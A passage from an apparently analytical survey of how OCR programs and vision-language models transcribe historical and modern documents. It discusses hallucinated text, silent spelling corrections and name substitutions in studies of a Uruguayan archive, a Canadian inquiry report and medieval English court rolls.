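Uruguay's national human rights institution allowed researchers to publish 175 pages from the archive. The researchers chose pages that were typical of the collection but contained no sensitive personal information, so the pages that matter most to investigators are probably underrepresented. The scans are pure black and white, and many have heavy noise. Belzarena and colleagues rated 46 pages as low quality, 55 as medium and 74 as high. At least one person corrected Tesseract's output to make the reference text.

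In July 2026, Gardella and colleagues published a test of 17 systems on these pages: four traditional OCR programs, ten specialised VLMs and three general-purpose VLMs. They tested only open systems they could run on their own computers, because the archive's privacy rules discourage sending pages to outside services. The results don't cover commercial models such as Gemini or GPT.

Models that accept free instructions received a strict prompt to preserve spelling, accents, abbreviations, dates and numbers. The prompt included the sentence "Do not invent missing text." The models were to mark unreadable text, and nothing else, as "[ilegible]", Spanish for "illegible". Systems with a built-in prompt used that prompt instead.

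The table gives results for six of the systems. Qwen 3.6 appears twice because the researchers ran it with and without its reasoning mode.

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | general | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
| Qwen 3.6 | general | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% |
| Gemma 4 | general | 3.27% | 10.06% | 9.40% |
| Surya-OCR | specialised | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
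| Qianfan-OCR | specialised | 4.45% | 23.75% | 12.77% |
| docTR | traditional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
| Tesseract | traditional | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |

Gardella and colleagues' conclusion that VLMs consistently outperform traditional OCR mostly holds for median CER, but not for mean CER. docTR had a lower mean CER than nine of the 14 VLM entries, including Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, which had the lowest median of all.

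docTR's high word error rate also makes it look worse than it is for some purposes. Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026), in *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, examined its output on the same pages and traced many of its errors in names and similar items to accented vowels and the letter ñ. One lost accent makes a whole word count as wrong, though a Spanish reader would still recognise it.

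### Pages that went badly wrong

Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had a median CER of 1.72 per cent but a mean of 11.17 per cent, which means that it copied most pages well and failed badly on some. The worse half of the pages must have averaged more than 20 per cent. For example, copying 158 pages with a CER of 1.72 per cent and returning nothing for the other 17 would give a mean of about 11.3 per cent.

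Gardella and colleagues found two ways models lost large amounts of text. Sometimes a model left out the beginning, middle or end of a page. Other times it copied correctly at first and then kept repeating the same few tokens, often where the document had a long row of dots. For a model that predicts each token from the ones before it, another dot is an obvious continuation after 20 dots.

Such a loop can push the CER above 100 per cent, because every extra character counts as an insertion. The pages average about 2,000 characters, so a loop of 10,000 characters would give a page a CER of about 500 per cent and raise the mean over 175 pages by nearly three points. Reading order probably contributes to the gap as well. If a model copies a table correctly but goes through the cells in a different order from the reference, much of the text counts as wrong.

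A researcher who opens a page full of repeated dots will see at once that something has failed. A missing paragraph in the middle of a page is harder to notice, but it raises the error rate considerably. The other failures in the study barely affect the error rate.

### Spelling corrected in one place and kept in another

The VLMs corrected some of the typists' spelling mistakes despite the instruction to preserve spelling. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode corrected "avejas" but kept "permamentes", a misspelling of *permanentes* ("permanent"). "Avejas" is one letter away from both *abejas* ("bees") and *ovejas* ("sheep"). The context may make clear which the typist meant, but a reader who sees only the corrected word doesn't know that the original could be read two ways.

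The inconsistency is itself a problem, because a reader who sees "permamentes" in a transcription could reasonably but wrongly assume that the model kept all the typist's mistakes. It is also surprising that the model kept this misspelling, since it is only one wrong letter in a long word, and m and n look similar, so it should have been easy to correct silently.

docTR didn't appear to correct spelling, but it misread letters, so its output wasn't necessarily closer to the page. Among the VLMs, Surya-OCR made fewer corrections than the others. When a word was hard to read, however, it often chose an English word, although the documents are in Spanish. Gardella and colleagues suggest that both habits may come from a language prior that favours English. A model with weaker expectations about Spanish has less reason to replace "avejas".

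### Words where there is nothing to read

Some parts of the films are so damaged that no text can be recovered. Gardella and colleagues gave several VLMs a page with such a patch, and most wrote plausible words there, which differed from model to model. The researchers take this as a sign that the words came from the models' language priors.

This inference is reasonable by Bayes' rule. If the patch has no trace of letters, the image fits every candidate word equally well, so the choice depends only on the model's prior. The models have learned different priors and may have transcribed the preceding lines differently, so they can produce different words. If legible traces of a word had survived, the models should have agreed on at least some of its letters.

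Disagreement between models shows only that the image didn't determine their output. The language prior is the better explanation for it because the words were plausible. Models whose vision encoders detected different letter shapes in the same noise could also disagree, but they would tend to produce nonsense. Surya-OCR's English words also support the language prior, since little in a Spanish typescript would lead a model to output English. Agreement between models wouldn't prove that their output came from the image, because models trained on similar text might all fill a gap with the same stock phrase.

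Models invented text even when they had been told to mark unreadable passages as "[ilegible]". That mark is only one possible continuation, and a model may instead output an ordinary word that fits the sentence.

A model can also invent text on pages that people can read. In *CHURRO*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave an eighteenth-century Dutch letter to the three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 VL, a small model since replaced by newer ones. It identified the document as a letter but couldn't transcribe it, and produced text such as "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"). That sentence is accurate and would be harmless in a catalogue entry, but as a transcription it attributes words to the writer that don't appear in the letter.

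Semnani and colleagues checked 50 of the model's transcriptions of historical documents and found major inventions in 36 per cent. They then trained the same model on about 97,000 pages whose transcriptions keep the original spelling, and found no such inventions in the output of the new model, CHURRO. With a sample of 50, the true rate could be as high as about 6 per cent, but the improvement is large and suggests that training can greatly reduce invention where the model hadn't learned to read the script. The Uruguayan patches are a different problem because they contain no text to read.

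### Names that changed on legible pages

When transcribing lists of names, some VLMs also added names that weren't in the document, even where the text was clear. The list format may encourage this, because after a dozen names the most likely continuation is another name, and only the page shows where the list stops. In an intelligence file, an added name could make someone appear to have been a suspect or a member of a banned organisation.

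Gardella and colleagues also found that models replaced the names of people and countries with those of other people and countries. In most of these cases the original words were clearly legible. The replacement was usually of the same type as the original, so the sentence still read naturally, with no sign of a change. A report that a man left for Paraguay could become one that he left for Uruguay, with almost no effect on the CER.

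The researchers attribute these changes to expectations about which names are likely. That is plausible, but they also note that the replacements usually looked similar to the originals, so some may have begun as misreadings. Their definition of a hallucination doesn't fully separate the two causes. It covers plausible text that the image doesn't support or that contradicts the image, but excludes visual mistakes such as reading e as c. Gemini's change of "Mae" to "Mac" in the Canadian inquiry report could fit either description.

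If expectations about names are the main cause, the replacements should tend to be more common than the original names, or to occur elsewhere on the page. Gardella and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Semnani and colleagues give a similar example in which a model changed "Suso" to "Süss". They list it among minor errors involving similar letters, but it would matter to anyone searching for Suso.

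The larger limitation is that Gardella and colleagues give examples of these failures but don't count them. The 17 systems, one of them in two modes, produced 3,150 transcriptions. A few examples show that models can swap names on legible pages, but not whether they do so on one page in ten or one in a thousand. Readers also can't use the examples to rank the models by how often they invent text.

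In an October 2026 follow-up, Mariño and colleagues marked 5,209 names, dates and other identifying details on the same pages and checked which of them each system had reproduced exactly. Qwen 3.6, the best VLM, reproduced 85 per cent of the personal names, while docTR, the best traditional program, reproduced 53 per cent. This difference is a strong reason to use the VLM despite the risk of substitutions.

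In reasoning mode, Qwen 3.6 reproduced only 59 per cent of the personal names. The other 41 per cent count as missing, whether the model changed the name, dropped an accent or skipped the whole page. The high mean CER in this mode suggests that skipped text accounts for many of the losses. Some pages also weigh heavily in the total, and one has 375 of the marked details, about 7 per cent. The measure doesn't penalise added names, so a model that copied a list perfectly and then added three people to it would still get full marks.

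## A modern public report converted by nine tools

The researchers who tested models on the Uruguayan archive gave examples of changed names but didn't count them, and many of their pages were damaged. The DAISY Consortium took a clean, recent document and tried to find every word that a range of conversion tools had changed. It ran most of the tools at least five times, so its results also show which changes recur.

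The document concerns the deadliest mass shooting in Canadian civilian history. In April 2020, a gunman driving a replica police car killed 22 people in Nova Scotia, beginning in the rural community of Portapique. The Mass Casualty Commission, the official inquiry into the shooting, published its final report, *Turning the Tide Together*, in 12 online volumes in 2023. The misprint "enable theme to provide" comes from this report. The 317 pages that DAISY used are evidently the executive summary, which contains most of the passages that the tools changed.

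### The text behind the page

A PDF file stores instructions for drawing each page. It usually also has a hidden text layer, which supplies the words when someone searches or copies text. A screen reader, which reads documents aloud to blind people, uses the same layer, including any errors in it. Many PDFs also lack marked headings or a reliable reading order, so a listener can't easily find a chapter or follow a page in columns. Libraries for blind readers therefore convert PDFs into braille, EPUB and other structured formats, and their readers depend on the conversion to keep the words intact.

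DAISY first assumed that the text layer of the inquiry's PDF was accurate and exported it with Adobe's Acrobat Pro as the reference text, but the layer had systematic faults. A PDF draws each character as a numbered shape, and a table called ToUnicode records which character each shape stands for. In this file, the table gave lower-case letters for many capital V's, I's and X's, so a screen reader gets "COvID-19" and "SUv" where the page shows "COVID-19" and "SUV". The layer also runs words together ("MassCasualtyCommission") and cuts "hall" to "hal".

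### Why most of the differences weren't errors

To compare a conversion with the reference, DAISY kept paragraphs of at least 100 characters, left out tables, and matched each paragraph to its counterpart in the conversion. That produced 1,404 pairs of text blocks, with about 70,000 words of prose, and DAISY then listed every word that differed within a pair. (The "two million words" in the study's title are these same words, counted again in each of about 30 conversions.)

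By this measure, Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 differed from the reference in 3.34 per cent of words, or one word in 30. When DAISY checked the differences against the printed page, Gemini was nearly always right. In about 478 cases the text layer had kept the hyphen of a word split across two lines, such as "estab-lished", and in about 175 it had a wrong lower-case letter. Gemini had changed the printed text in only four cases, or one word in 17,500.

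The published categories don't add up to the total. A rate of 3.34 per cent over 70,000 words is about 2,340 differences, but the categories cover only about 660. DAISY doesn't explain the gap, though it may have counted some repeated words only once. The count of four genuine changes doesn't depend on the total, because DAISY checked each candidate.

Scoring against the text layer would have counted hundreds of Gemini's correct readings as errors. MuPDF, which extracts the text layer without using the page image, would have scored almost perfectly even with "COvID-19" in its output.

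The comparison would apparently miss any paragraph that a tool skipped or invented, because that paragraph would have no counterpart. It also leaves out short lines, such as those on a page of the report that lists the victims by name, each on a line of well under 100 characters. This matters because models added people to lists of names in the Uruguayan test.

### Gemini's four changes and a stricter prompt

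The first prompt gave Gemini detailed instructions on structure, footnotes and tables but didn't ask for a verbatim copy. Besides changing "theme" to "them", Gemini changed "would came back to visit" to "would come", replaced one letter in the name Mi'kmag'ki, and turned the surname Mae into Mac. (Mi'kmag'ki comes from the language of the Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous people of the region.)

In the Mass Casualty Commission's report, "would came back to visit" and "née Mae" appear in tributes that the victims' families wrote or approved. Other tools also changed words in these tributes. Unusual spellings may be common there because the Commission printed the families' words with little editing. If so, a silent correction alters what a bereaved person wrote.

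DAISY then added a rule telling Gemini to copy the text character for character, without correcting errors or changing the spelling of names. The rule ended with "Fidelity to the source always outranks readability." It allowed Gemini to rejoin words hyphenated at the end of a line, drop running headers and page numbers, and mark up the structure.

In five runs with the new prompt, Gemini always kept "theme" and "Mae". Two runs still changed "came" to "come", and one of these also altered Mi'kmag'ki. A third changed "to provided support services" to "to provide", a fourth wrote "We'rekopekwitk" for the Mi'kmaq name We'kopekwitk, and the fifth had no errors. DAISY reports that no names changed in any run, which contradicts its own list. "We'rekopekwitk" is hardly a correction, and the extra letters may come from the English contraction "we're", since "We'" is followed far more often by "re"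 than by "kopekwitk".

The new prompt probably helped, but DAISY reports only one run with the original prompt. The six runs contain nine changes, four of them in that first run. If the prompt made no difference and each change was equally likely to fall in any run, the first run would contain four or more about one time in 20. Gemini also kept "Theme" in all five later runs, while three other tools corrected it every time, which is some further evidence that the prompt helped. The result also fits FaithC4, where a no-correction prompt reduced errors without eliminating them.

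DAISY sensibly recommends that anyone converting documents with a language model explicitly instruct it not to edit. The DAISY Consortium's *PDF Conversions Put to the Test* (2026), a companion benchmark of seven conversion services, makes the stronger claim that fidelity is "mostly a prompt-level decision". The evidence is one model's output on one document. DAISY didn't report trying a stricter prompt on the other tools, and not every conversion service lets users change the instructions.

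### The other tools with a language model

For the remaining tools, DAISY compared each word with the word at the same place in the output of the deterministic tools, which produce identical output every time. If the deterministic tools agreed with each other and the conversion differed, DAISY counted a genuine change and confirmed it by eye on the page. Two of the deterministic tools, MuPDF and Acrobat, take their text from the same layer, so their agreement counts as only one source of evidence, and the credibility of the results depends on the check against the page.

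| Tool | Runs | Changes in every run | Changes that varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3.5, strict prompt | 5 | none | up to two small changes per run |
| Marker | 7 | seven rewrites, including "denturist" to "dentist" | misread Mi'kmaq words, a damaged web address |
| Mistral OCR | 5 | "Portapique" to "Portuguese", "Commr." to "Comm.", "theme" to "them" | how often "Portuguese" appeared (three to five times) |
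| Equalify Reflow | 5 | "theme" to "them", about 260 double quotation marks to single | up to three paraphrases per run, one wrong highway number |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | 5 | not fully reported | dropped digits, misread Mi'kmaq words |

Marker is a pipeline of neural networks that converts documents. DAISY ran it five times in its balanced mode and once each in its fast and accurate modes, and all seven runs made the same seven changes. Four of them corrected misprints ("theme", "came", "that" and "provided"), and one added an apostrophe to "Grammies". The other two replaced correct words. Marker changed Michaella, the name of a victim's daughter, to the more usual Michaela, and "denturist" to "dentist".

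A denturist makes and fits dentures but isn't a dentist. According to the Mass Casualty Commission, the gunman and one of his victims were both denturists and had met through the province's small denturist community. A reader of Marker's version could miss that connection or get it wrong.

Mistral OCR, a commercial service, changed Portapique to "Portuguese" at least once in every run, but copied the name correctly in most of the dozens of places it occurs. The report often uses the phrase "in Portapique", and "in Portuguese" is common in English, which may have made the substitution more likely. Mistral OCR also shortened "Commr.", the report's abbreviation for commissioner, to "Comm."

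Equalify Reflow extracts the text with other software, then has a language model edit it against an image of each page. Equalify, the project behind the tool, says the model is Claude Haiku. Reflow changed "theme" and the quotation marks in every run, but its paraphrases differed each time. In one run, it wrote that a woman had been "hearing about the shootings", although in the report she had been reading about them on Facebook. In another, it changed "firehall" to "firehouse" and "comradery" to "camaraderie", and replaced a dash with the verb "frames". One run had no paraphrases.

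The first run also changed Highway 4 to Highway 2. The gunman drove on both roads, and the report mentions each many times, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the number.

Equalify says Reflow logs each edit's location and the model's explanation for it, and an administrator can review the edits before the document is final. DAISY doesn't say whether the log included the paraphrases it found.

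Ordinary quality scores are unlikely to reveal changes as rare as these. Marker shared the top score, 92 per cent, in the DAISY Consortium's companion benchmark. That benchmark used different documents and rated 12 features, such as headings, tables and text extraction, as met, partially met or not met.

### PaddleOCR and the tools without a language model

DAISY describes PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 inconsistently. Its table says the tool has no language model, its text calls the tool a vision-language model, and the companion benchmark says it never reworded anything. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5*, who developed the tool, list a small language model, ERNIE-4.5-0.3B, among its parts. It therefore belongs with the VLMs. (*PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026) presents its successor.)

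PaddleOCR-VL has only a very small language model, but it also made silent corrections. DAISY found eight to twelve errors in each run, of which five to eight smoothed the grammar or replaced a word with a more common one. For example, the Commission had written that a police decision "disserved" the victims' families, and PaddleOCR-VL wrote "dissolved". The other errors were misreadings, such as "Cobeguid" for the place name Cobequid and ":30" for "11:30".

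The remaining three tools, MuPDF, Acrobat and ABBYY FineReader 14, do not use a language model. (DAISY counts nine tools but names eight, apparently because Gemini appears twice in its table, once for each prompt.) MuPDF and Acrobat copied "theme", "came" and "Mae" exactly, but they also copied the faults in the text layer.

FineReader, a traditional OCR program, reads the page image, so it got "COVID-19" right and also kept the misprints. With its language set to English, it made seven errors, including "Resume" for "Résumé" and "franpais" for "français". When DAISY added French to the settings, only one error remained, "Utoya" for the Norwegian name Utøya. Gemini with the strict prompt also averaged one error per conversion, but its errors differed from run to run, whereas FineReader's missing stroke was predictable from its language settings.

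These counts are low partly because a professionally edited report has few misprints to correct. Between them, the tools corrected five misprints: "theme", "came", "that", "provided" and "include". Marker corrected four of the five in every run, while Gemini with the strict prompt made three of a possible 25 corrections. These shares leave out any misprints that every tool copied. For example, one tribute in the Mass Casualty Commission's report has "will live in on through her children", and DAISY lists no change to it by any tool. Gemini's original rate of one change in 17,500 words is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a document with more misprints.

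### What recurring and varying changes show

DAISY argues that Marker's identical rewrites must come from a language model rather than the stage that recognises characters, but repetition alone doesn't show this. FineReader, which has no language model, would also write "Utoya" every time. A network that reads the same image and always outputs its most probable token will repeat any error, whatever caused it.

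The wording of the changes is better evidence. If these were recognition errors, Marker would have had to miss exactly the letters "ur" in "denturist" and detect an apostrophe in "Grammies" where the page has none. Gemini, Marker, Mistral OCR and Reflow all changed "theme" to "them", which is easier to explain by a tendency to produce ordinary English than by four separate failures to detect the final e.

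A change that varies between runs probably means that the possible readings were closer in probability. Language models often pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a reading with a probability of 40 per cent would appear in about two runs out of five. But variation doesn't identify the cause of a change either. Reflow's paraphrases varied, but so did Marker's misreadings of Mi'kmaq words and PaddleOCR-VL's dropped digits, which both look like visual errors.

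Five runs are also too few to separate the two patterns sharply. A change with a 60 per cent chance of appearing in each run has about an 8 per cent chance of appearing in all five, and one with a 30 per cent chance in each run has about a 17 per cent chance of appearing in none. Gemini may therefore still correct "theme" occasionally under the strict prompt.

A change can also recur in one place and vary in another. Mistral OCR wrote "Portuguese" five, three, three, five and three times. These counts would fit three places that it always changed and two that it changed only sometimes, but DAISY doesn't give the locations.

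An editor who compares two conversions by Reflow will probably notice that one has "firehall" and the other "firehouse". Two conversions by Marker will both have "dentist", so the editor can find that error only by checking the original page.

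## Medieval English court rolls: correction that helps and misleads

Looking at the page rarely settles a doubtful reading in the rolls of the medieval English royal courts as easily as it does in the Canadian report, where an editor who doubts the word "dentist" in a conversion can look at the page and see "denturist". Clerks wrote the rolls in fast, heavily abbreviated Latin, and even an expert cannot tell some of the letters apart by shape. A transcriber therefore needs expectations about the language to produce any text at all.

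The rolls record the early cases of the common law, and about eleven million pages of them are online. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* that only a few dozen scholars can read them. The team built a web tool called Glyph Machina to transcribe the rolls.

### Strokes and abbreviations

The clerks usually wrote i, n and m as one, two and three short vertical strokes, called minims. The letter u also has two. If a clerk wrote *commune* ("common") in full, ten strokes stand in a row between the o and the e. The last letter in such a row takes up one stroke (i), two (n or u) or three (m), so the number of ways to divide k strokes into letters is

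r(k) = r(k − 1) + 2r(k − 2) + r(k − 3)

with r(0) = 1 and r = 0 for negative numbers. Ten strokes give 1,278 possibilities. If the strokes are evenly spaced, the image fits all of them equally well, and a reader chooses "mmun" only because *commune* is a word that makes sense there. With the misprint "theme", expectation worked against clear letters, but here it supplies what the letters leave open.

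Abbreviations are different, because a transcriber can copy them as they stand. About half the words in the rolls lack one or more letters, and only sometimes does a bar or loop mark the gap. A literal copy might have *p'd'co* where an expanded one has *predicto* ("aforesaid"). Most readers want the expanded form. Glyph Machina expands abbreviations silently, as most printed editions of these rolls do. Its user guide warns readers about this, but the output doesn't show which letters the clerk wrote.

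The choice also affects the scores. Zhang and colleagues' reference text expands every abbreviation, so a perfect literal copy would have about half its words marked wrong. They report a word error rate of 81 per cent for an existing model trained on CATMuS, a collection of medieval transcriptions that keep abbreviations, but much of that may reflect the different convention. *When Simpler Is Better* (Bui, Arafat and colleagues, 2026), a test of systems that transcribe and translate medieval Latin, used a reference text that kept the abbreviations. Recognisers therefore got no credit for expanding them, although expansion helped the translator most, and the recogniser with the lowest character error rate didn't lead to the best translations.

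### From 79 to 88 per cent of words

Zhang and colleagues transcribed 4,029 lines from 193 cases. They chose most of the cases by hand, picking varied handwriting from between 1272 and 1461. A case of about 15 lines took their two specialists at least an hour to transcribe. The team kept 427 lines, from 20 cases, for testing.

The recogniser is a small neural network of the kind that traditional OCR uses. Because it learned from expanded transcriptions, it also outputs letters that aren't on the parchment. By itself it got 79 per cent of the words right.

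Adding a simple language model based on pairs of neighbouring words raised this to 82 per cent. The researchers trained that model only on their own transcriptions. When they used a Latin library of 215 million words instead, the results got slightly worse, presumably because literature and philosophy are a poor guide to what a court clerk would write.

They then gave the text, without the image, to Gemini 3 Pro and asked it to correct the mistakes while keeping the line breaks and roughly the same number of words. Accuracy rose to 88 per cent, and 19 of the 20 test cases improved. In the other, the word error rate rose from 14 to 19 per cent.

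| System | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 6.5% | 20.6% |
| Network and simple language model | 6.0% | 17.8% |
| The same, corrected by Gemini | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| TrOCR | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| TrOCR, corrected by Gemini | 5.9% | 14.9% |

Gemini did far worse when it had to read the images itself, in a test from around December 2025. Of the 20 cases, it transcribed three acceptably (a word error rate below 30 per cent), returned nothing for two and invented text for nine. The prompt told it to make its best guess when unsure instead of marking the doubt. That probably contributed to the errors, but it is unlikely to explain whole lines that appear nowhere in the manuscript. Newer models may do better, as this one improved on the previous version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced no reasonable transcriptions.

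### Fewer errors, but harder to notice

To see how useful the transcriptions were to a historian, Zhang and colleagues chose a difficult 161-word case from a roll about fifty years older than those in their dataset. The network made 24 errors in it, and Gemini's correction reduced the number to 10.

The medievalists on the team graded errors by how much harm they do. The mildest is a misspelling that a reader can easily understand. An incomprehensible word is worse, but it prompts the reader to go back to the manuscript. The most dangerous error is a wrong word that fits the sense, because nothing suggests that it is wrong.

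In the first four lines, the network made ten errors, of which one was of the dangerous kind. Gemini's version had only four errors, but three of them were dangerous. These lines cite a rule about when tenants owe "suit", meaning attendance at their lord's court. The researchers give five words from them as examples:

| Manuscript | Meaning | Network | After Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| commune | common | tonmunti | communi |
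| totius | of the whole | toti | (left out) |
| provisum | provided | peris | provisum |
| sectam | suit | seatm | sectam |
| ea | those things | ea | eam |

Gemini's restoration of *provisum* from "peris" is impressive, since four of the word's eight letters are missing. Its other changes show how correction can mislead. The network's "toti" is visibly wrong in its sentence, so a careful reader would check it and find *totius*. Gemini omits the word, leaving a phrase that means "by the common counsel of our realm". This is good Latin, so the reader has no reason to check it.

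Gemini introduced an error when it changed *ea* to *eam*, since the network had read the word correctly and the manuscript is especially clear there. It probably made the change because the pronoun seems to refer to *sectam*, which is feminine and singular, so standard Latin would have *eam*. *Communi* is likewise the regular form after the preposition *de*. But many of the clerks wrote imperfect Latin, and Gemini had only the text and an instruction to correct mistakes, which wasn't enough to distinguish the network's errors from the clerks'. It corrected both, much as the copyists of Revelation repaired the grammar of "from he who is".

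A historian who checks every word that looks wrong and trusts the rest would be left with one error in the network's version of these four lines and three in Gemini's. Someone who checks nothing is better off with Gemini's version, which has four errors to the network's ten. Four lines are a tiny sample, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the grades for the whole test set, so the size of the effect is unknown. Even so, they sensibly recommend never using the corrected version without the network's version beside it, and their tool lets users switch between the two.

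### TrOCR's guesses

TrOCR stayed closer than Qwen to the shapes on the page in eighteenth-century English print. But when Zhang and colleagues compared TrOCR with their own much smaller network on the court rolls, TrOCR was the less faithful model. It often produced a grammatical Latin word that had nothing to do with the case.

TrOCR got fewer words wrong than the network with its simple language model (16.3 against 17.8 per cent) but more characters (6.9 against 6.0 per cent). The ratio of character to word error rates implies that TrOCR's wrong words contained, on average, about a quarter more character errors than the network's.

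A person who knows Latin can recover *sectam* from the network's "seatm", which keeps five of its six letters. A fluent but unrelated word keeps little of that evidence, so the right reading is harder to work out, for Gemini as well as for a human reader. Gemini cut the word error rate of the network's text by a third, but that of TrOCR's text by less than a tenth.

The researchers started from a version of TrOCR already trained on *TRIDIS* (2025), a large collection of medieval documents. Most of the transcriptions in TRIDIS silently expand all abbreviations and modernise the punctuation. Training on them may have made TrOCR more likely to guess, but the smaller network also learned from expanded text, so TrOCR's stronger language prior is probably the main cause of its guessing.

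### Correcting text without the page

Libraries hold millions of pages of old, faulty OCR and usually can't afford to process the scans again. Many therefore hope that a language model can correct the text without the scans, as Gemini did with the rolls.

In 2025, *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* compared seven models on eighteenth-century English books and on Finnish newspapers from 1836 to 1918. GPT-4o reduced the character error rate by 58 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Finnish. The other six models, all openly available, made the Finnish text worse, though five of them improved the English.

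Even GPT-4o's success depends on what counts as an error. The scoring treated the long s (ſ) as an ordinary s, and the old Finnish w as a modern v. When the researchers counted those modernisations as errors, GPT-4o's improvement in English fell to 35 per cent, and its Finnish output became 10 per cent worse than the uncorrected text.

The paper also prints a typical reply from a Llama model, which lists the errors it has fixed. The model changed "pi&ure" to "picture", which fixed a real OCR error. It then changed "it's" to "its", but eighteenth-century writers often put an apostrophe in the possessive, so the model was probably changing the book's original spelling rather than fixing an OCR error.

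By July 2026 the best systems were much better. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) compared systems from four teams on English, French and German texts. The winning system, from the National Library of France and the company Mistral, lowered the error rate (a variant of CER) from 2.26 to 0.50 per cent. Its developers had trained it further on about 80 billion tokens of historical documents.

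Gains were small where the text was already good. On the cleanest German pages, the best system only reduced the error rate from 0.40 to 0.29 per cent. Another team used Qwen3-8B, a small general model, without further training, and its French output was slightly worse than the uncorrected text. The competition's goal was searchable text rather than diplomatic transcription. Its scoring ignores capitals and punctuation, and its reference texts don't keep the long s, so a system could modernise all three without lowering its score.

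A month later, *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) reported worse results from the same small model on modern Spanish studies of the Visigoths. Correction lowered the overall accuracy of all five extraction methods it was tried on. Marker's character accuracy fell from 98.7 to 82.8 per cent. In one case the model replaced the correct Latin word *possessores* ("owners") with the Spanish *poseedores*. This change is unsurprising, since the prompt described the model as an expert in Spanish and instructed it to correct spelling. Such swaps alone can't account for a loss of 16 points, so the model probably also dropped or added whole passages.

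Text-only correction seems to help most when the input is poor and the kind of text is very familiar to the model. The court rolls meet both conditions, since nearly a fifth of the input words were wrong and the legal formulas are very repetitive. The Russian books that Levchenko tested had less familiar spelling, and correction without the image made their transcriptions worse.

### Transcribing first and normalising afterwards

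Zhang and colleagues' network reads the strokes and expands the abbreviations in one step, so when it outputs a wrong word, a reader can't tell whether it misread a letter or chose the wrong expansion. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (Clérice, Bawden and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model of this kind that expanded *dia* to *diaconus* ("deacon") where the text meant *diabolus* ("devil"). If the system had also kept the literal *dia*, a reader could have seen, without consulting the manuscript, that the letters were right and the expansion wrong.

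The proposed method separates copying the text from editing it. First, a recogniser produces a nearly literal copy, merging different shapes of the same letter but keeping abbreviations and spelling. Then another model expands the abbreviations, separates u from v and i from j, regularises capitals and repairs recognition errors where it can. It should leave historical spellings, punctuation and numerals unchanged.

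The second model should also leave some abbreviations unexpanded. In a medical text, it can safely expand "G. dixit" ("G. said") to "Galenus dixit", because the context points to the physician Galen. But in a charter, "S. Parisiensis" ("S. the Parisian") could be Stephanus, Severinus or somebody else, so the model should keep the initial.

To train such a model, Clérice and colleagues matched automatic transcriptions of medieval manuscripts with printed editions of the same works, which gave about 4.7 million pairs of short passages. On 588 test passages that a philologist had corrected, the model had a character error rate of 6.7 per cent and a word error rate of 20.7 per cent. The character error rate was 64.8 per cent for an existing model for the same task and 139.9 per cent for Llama 3 8B with prompting alone.

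One word in five is still a lot, although most of the test passages contained recognition errors that the model had to repair. The model was compared only with other normalising models, so the comparison doesn't show that two steps are more accurate than one. The argument for separating them is that it makes errors traceable.

The second model still over-normalises. It tends to replace medieval Latin spellings with classical ones, writing *ph* for *f* and *-tio-* for *-cio-*, against the task's rules. It also expands *Io.* to *Johannis* without enough context. This is partly due to the editions it was trained on. In the typical Old French training passage, about half the words differed from the manuscript transcription in ways that abbreviations don't explain, compared with about a fifth in Latin. Some of these differences are recognition errors or variants between manuscripts, but others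 are editors' spelling changes, which the model learned to copy.

Modernising spelling as a separate task has similar risks. Domingo and Casacuberta (2025), in *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models*, tested four systems on early modern Spanish and Slovene. An older statistical method did best overall. In a line from a Cervantes play, all four correctly changed *moço* ("lad") to *mozo*, but three, including the statistical one, also changed *Salid* ("get out") to *Salí* ("I went out"). The two language models also omitted the end of a sentence from *Don Quixote*. A reader who has the original spelling can find both errors by comparing the texts.

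The two steps can also work on court rolls. *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (Isom, 2025) describes a process in which a specialised recogniser first copies the text with its abbreviations. A language model corrects that copy against the image without expanding anything. The model then expands the abbreviations, and a last pass corrects names and lists alternatives for doubtful ones. Word error rates were about 2 to 7 per cent. These are lower than Zhang and colleagues' 12 per cent, but they come from only four cases, which are not the ones Zhang and colleagues used.

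The workflow still made errors that fit the context. In one case it changed a dispute over the detention of a bullock (*unius boviculi*) into one over goods (*bonorum*). For another case, Isom prints every stage side by side. The recogniser read a surname as "Grome", and the expansion stage kept that reading. The last pass corrected it to "Brome" and put "Grome" in brackets after the first "Brome". The same pass, which was supposed to deal with names, also changed the medieval spelling *capcionem* ("taking") to *captionem*, without giving the original in brackets.

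## Machine changes compared with copyists' changes

Some of the models' errors would look familiar to an editor of medieval manuscripts. Marker wrote "dentist" for "denturist", much as a Greek scribe wrote "frightened" for "startled". If such resemblances reflect the same tendencies, what scholars know about copyists can help people who rely on machine transcriptions, but superficial resemblances could mislead them.

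None of the studies of the five cases sorts model errors into the textual critics' classes, so the pairings in the table below are an interpretation of the published examples. Karamolegkou and colleagues instead classify VLM errors in Ancient Greek editions by form. They assign each error to only one of eight categories, which include wrong accents, confused letters, omissions and substituted words. Mistakes in accents and other diacritics make up 37 to 57 per cent of the VLMs' errors in Greek.

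A scheme of this kind would count both "dentist" for "denturist" and "firehouse" for "firehall" as substituted words. A textual critic would separate them, because the first replaces a rare word with a simpler one and the second replaces a Canadian word with an American one. Critics classify changes by their direction, which takes more judgement to identify, and one change can fit several classes.

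| Class of change | Example from a copyist | Example from a model | Rate measured for models? |
|---|---|---|---|
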